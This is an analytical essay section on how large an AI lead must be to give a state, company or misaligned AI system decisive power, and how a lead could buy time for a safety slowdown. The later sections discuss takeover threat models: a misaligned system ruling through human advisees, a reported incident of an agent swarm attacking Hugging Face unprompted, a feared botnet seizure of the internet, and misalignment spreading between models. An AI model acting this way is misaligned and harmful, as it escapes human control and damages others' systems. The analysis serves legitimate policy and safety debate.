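### A lead during a slow take-off

Kokotajlo has also argued that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if AI progress is gradual. In a "soft" take-off, AI would go gradually from roughly human ability to far beyond it, in a period resembling the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In an August 2019 post, Kokotajlo estimated that a project could then gain a lead of 0.3 to 3 years, equivalent to thirty years at the old pace. He thought a thirty-year lead had been enough to give a nation-state a decisive advantage in the past. He added that the argument would fail if leaks also became ten or more times faster.

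His later review corrected the way he had compared leads in ideas with leads in time. A further problem is that AI may not speed up every part of a conquest equally. Suppose the work divides into a part that AI speeds up, such as research and planning, and a part that it does not, such as building factories or moving ships:

C = (time for the first part ÷ speed-up) + time for the second part

If the first part would once have taken ten years and the second always takes six months, a tenfold speed-up gives a C of 1.5 years, half the length of a three-year lead. A hundredfold speed-up gives a C of about 0.6 years, but the lead is then only 0.3 years. Faster progress therefore makes a decisive advantage harder to get if the leader has to build things. This doesn't apply if the leader can win with software alone, for example by breaking into a rival's computer networks, because the second part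 then takes almost no time.

### States: how fast could one convert a lead?

Public estimates of C for a state are sparse. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggests that automated labour could raise economic growth to tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would far outgrow its rivals' "within at most a decade". He thinks a decisive military advantage would not require "godlike advances", and imagines millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones.

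Faster economic growth can make a country dominant only if it can keep the technology behind that growth from its rival for years. If one economy grows by 30 percent a year and another of the same size by 3 percent, the first is about ten times as large after ten years but only 15 percent larger after seven months. If the follower then copies the technology and grows just as fast, the gap stays at 15 percent. Military dominance might come sooner, but the leader would still have to manufacture the new weapons.

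The American monopoly on nuclear weapons should make both sides of this dispute cautious. It lasted 49 months, far longer than today's AI lags, yet the United States did not use it to prevent the Soviet bomb. The country had only about 50 bombs as late as 1948, a war would have put Soviet troops deep into western Europe, and American leaders were reluctant to start one. So a long lead in a very destructive weapon did not give the United States lasting control, though a more ruthless government with more bombs might have gained it.

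Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI, but asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would become military domination. He says the usual account leaves out factors such as manufacturing, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics. An AI lead would have to outweigh all of these in a few months. China also has nuclear weapons, so the United States would need to disable them or be confident of stopping them, and a failed attempt could be catastrophic. These obstacles make a C of under seven months look unlikely for one great power against another, unless AI-run hacking turns out to be far more powerful than anything seen so far.

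A longer lead would be more likely to be decisive. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead because whoever leads can shape the rules for AI. In its favourable scenario, summarised in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*, Washington closes the gaps in its chip and cloud controls and acts against distillation, and the American lead in model intelligence grows to between 12 and 24 months. Setting the rules falls well short of what Bostrom defines as a decisive strategic advantage, but that influence may last longer than any particular model.

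Months may also be the wrong measure of the lead. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that the real American advantage is computing power, which he puts at nine to one. If both countries had equally good models, the United States could still run about nine times as many AI workers. If China put half its computing power into research, the United States could match that amount and have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else (8.5 ÷ 0.5). On this view, a lag of zero months would not mean equal power, because copying a model does not copy the chips. But this is an advantage in quantity, and in a war between nuclear powers, the side with more computing power has the same difficulty turning that advantage into control.

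### Rivals who act first

The standard reply to fears of a single dominant AI power is that close rivals will join forces against the frontrunner. *Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of personal notes on the debate, attributes a similar argument to Paul Christiano, that runners-up with almost equally capable AI could fight back fairly effectively. Kokotajlo set out to dispute the standard reply in 2019.

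Rivals may also act before the leader is ready. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect states to sabotage any project that threatens to give a rival dominance, by hacking it or, in extreme cases, by attacking its data centres. A rival could do this without advanced AI, but it would have to notice the danger and respond within the time C. Noticing is harder when companies keep their best models private.

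The Inca emperor Atahualpa had thousands of soldiers nearby and could probably have destroyed the Spanish before the meeting at which Pizarro seized him, but he misjudged what they would do. The Aztecs' neighbours formed a coalition against the Aztecs, whom they knew and resented, rather than against the Spanish. A smaller country today might similarly side with an AI leader against a neighbour it fears more.

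A leader that expects interference also has a reason to hurry. Cortés had defied his superiors, and other Spaniards were ready to take his place, so he could have lost the conquest by waiting for a stronger position. A government that expects sabotage next year may be tempted to use its advantage this year, before it is sure of winning.

### A company in the lead

A company has a much harder task than a state, because it has to get control before other companies match its model and before its own government steps in. That government can reach its data centres, staff and bank accounts. If the government openly opposed the company, a lead of four to seven months over other developers would help it little.

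A short lead could more plausibly be decisive through allies, as in Mexico. In 1757 the East India Company's commander in Bengal, Robert Clive, had about 3,000 soldiers against an army of perhaps 50,000 at Plassey. He had already bought the support of the opposing general, Mir Jafar, most of whose troops stood aside. Eight years later the Company was collecting Bengal's taxes. Better weapons played a small part. The Company later lost control to the British government, which began supervising it in 1784 and took over its territory in 1858, but Bengal did not regain its independence.

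Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Sam Altman of OpenAI considers the concentration of power in one person or company one of the two major risks of AI. A company's lead would be decisive if it lasted long enough for the company to make a government depend on it. That could take less time than a war, and rival companies could be close behind throughout without being able to prevent it.

### An AI system in the lead, and followers with the same fault

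The leader could also be a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. Kokotajlo's essay is mainly about this case. He argues that such a system would not need miraculous weapons, because it could work through people who take its advice. A faction of humans with AI advisers might defeat the others and then find that the advisers were in charge.

The most specific recent warning is in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which discusses a July 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess about when the ability will exist, not how long a takeover would take, and a swarm that controlled the internet's computers would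 not necessarily control countries. But such an attack would require little to be built, so its C could be short.

Quick diffusion may give no protection against this kind of leader. Equally strong systems from other developers could check the leader's system if they are on people's side, but if they are misaligned too, people face several hostile systems instead of one. The conquistadors were similarly disunited, but their quarrels did not save the Aztecs or the Incas. Kokotajlo expects AI systems to be able to take over even while competing fiercely with each other.

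How much diffusion helps depends on whether the systems' faults are independent. Suppose each leading system has a 10 percent chance of being dangerously misaligned. With five independent systems, the chance that at least one is misaligned is 41 percent (1 − 0.9^5). In most of those cases only one is faulty, and the other four could help people contain it. If any fault would be shared by all five, the chance is only 10 percent, but if it happens, nobody has a sound system to defend with.

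There are reasons to expect different developers' models to share faults. Amodei reports that similar, though less severe, incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The channels that shorten leads can also spread faults. Whoever steals a model's weights also gets its hidden faults. *Subliminal Learning* (Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student model can pick up a teacher's traits, including misalignment, even from training data that seems unrelated to them, such as lists of numbers. The effect appeared only when student and teacher started from the same base model, so it applies less to a Chinese developer that distils Claude into its own model.

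The spread of guns could protect Korea because guns have no goals of their own, but the spread of misaligned AI would not protect anyone in that way.

### A lead as time for caution

A leader can also use its lead to slow down. Amodei argues that pausing AI made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about today's dangers from the weak models of the time. With current models, he believes an extra year or two, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He proposes outside evaluators working inside each company, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally an agreement with authoritarian governments, all without halting training.

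Qian quotes Amodei as saying that slowing down within democracies "will be limited by the lead that US companies have", since otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. President Trump has opposed slowing down at all, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins".

How much time a lead can buy depends on what happens to the followers when the leader slows. Let k be the share of the leader's slowdown that passes on to them. If American companies give up a month of progress and Chinese companies lose half a month as a result, k is 0.5. Each month of delay then costs (1 − k) months of lead, so:

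longest delay = lead ÷ (1 − k)

| Share of the slowdown passed on (k) | Delay from a 7-month lead | Delay from a 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 9 months |
| 0.25 | 9 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 14 months | 18 months |
| 0.75 | 28 months | 36 months |

If Chinese progress did not depend on American progress, a seven-month lead would cover less than one of Amodei's two years. For the lead to cover one year, Chinese companies would have to slow down about 42 percent as much as American companies. For it to cover both years, they would have to slow down about 71 percent as much.

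ChinaTalk gives some reason to think the share is well above zero. It starts from Epoch AI's average lag of seven months and adds about two because American companies hold back their best models for longer, which is the reason for the nine-month column. It also cites an Institute for Progress estimate that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That should produce a lead of about 13 months, about half of which Chinese laboratories recover through distillation. ChinaTalk compares this to a cyclist sheltering from the wind behind another. If the leader slows down, the follower can catch up but then has to face the wind alone.

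That suggests that k would start low and rise. Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models until they had closed most of the gap, and only then would the lack of newer ones hurt them. A leader that relied on a high k from the first month could lose much of its lead before the slowdown reached its followers. ChinaTalk still thinks that limits on computing power or on AI-run research would erase a sizable part of American companies' lead, but probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for safety tests might not shrink the lead at all, because rivals would also have to wait for them.

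Parrack reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He estimates that a leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese one can do research about 1.9 times as fast, so it could match Chinese progress with part of its resources and put the rest into safety and security. Slowing down might not delay American companies much, since accidents had already set OpenAI back weeks or months. He puts the most weight on security, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival can steal it overnight. His case is weaker if the chip controls fail or if China pools its computing power while American companies do not, and he considers both possibilities.

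In her December reply to Amodei, Qian tries to explain why nobody in Washington could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She argues that the fear of China rests less on measurements of models than on other supposed Chinese advantages, such as talent, electricity and data. She thinks most of these matter little during a slowdown. China's extra electricity, for instance, cannot make up for its shortage of advanced chips, and DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025.

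If Qian is right, widening the lead will not by itself make anyone slow down, because any lead will feel too small. She argues persuasively that we lack a figure for how large a lead is enough, but this doesn't show that the worry about too small a lead is groundless. A government might reasonably want a margin for what benchmarks don't measure, but it should be able to say roughly how large.

The dispute also depends on step 5. If a few months' lead can never be decisive, there is less reason to fear that China will gain one, and so less reason to reject a slowdown. Amodei's limit makes sense only if a Chinese lead of some length would be dangerous. Bauschard calls that claim "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks why the United States should expect to remain in control of AI if it becomes strong enough to override every other source of national power.

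*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* acknowledges that restraint could give ground to authoritarian governments, and that a backlog of unused progress could do harm when released. It still favours building the ability to slow down, arguing that even limited or temporary success would help.

Amodei's last step needs Beijing's cooperation, and his means of protecting the lead make that harder to get. His essay asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. China's commerce ministry criticised the essay within two days, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). "AI 2040", a plan that Kokotajlo co-wrote and discussed on a Lawfare podcast, proposes a different bargain. Under it, the United States and China would be extremely open with each other about their AI research, so that neither has to race without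 knowing how far ahead the other is.
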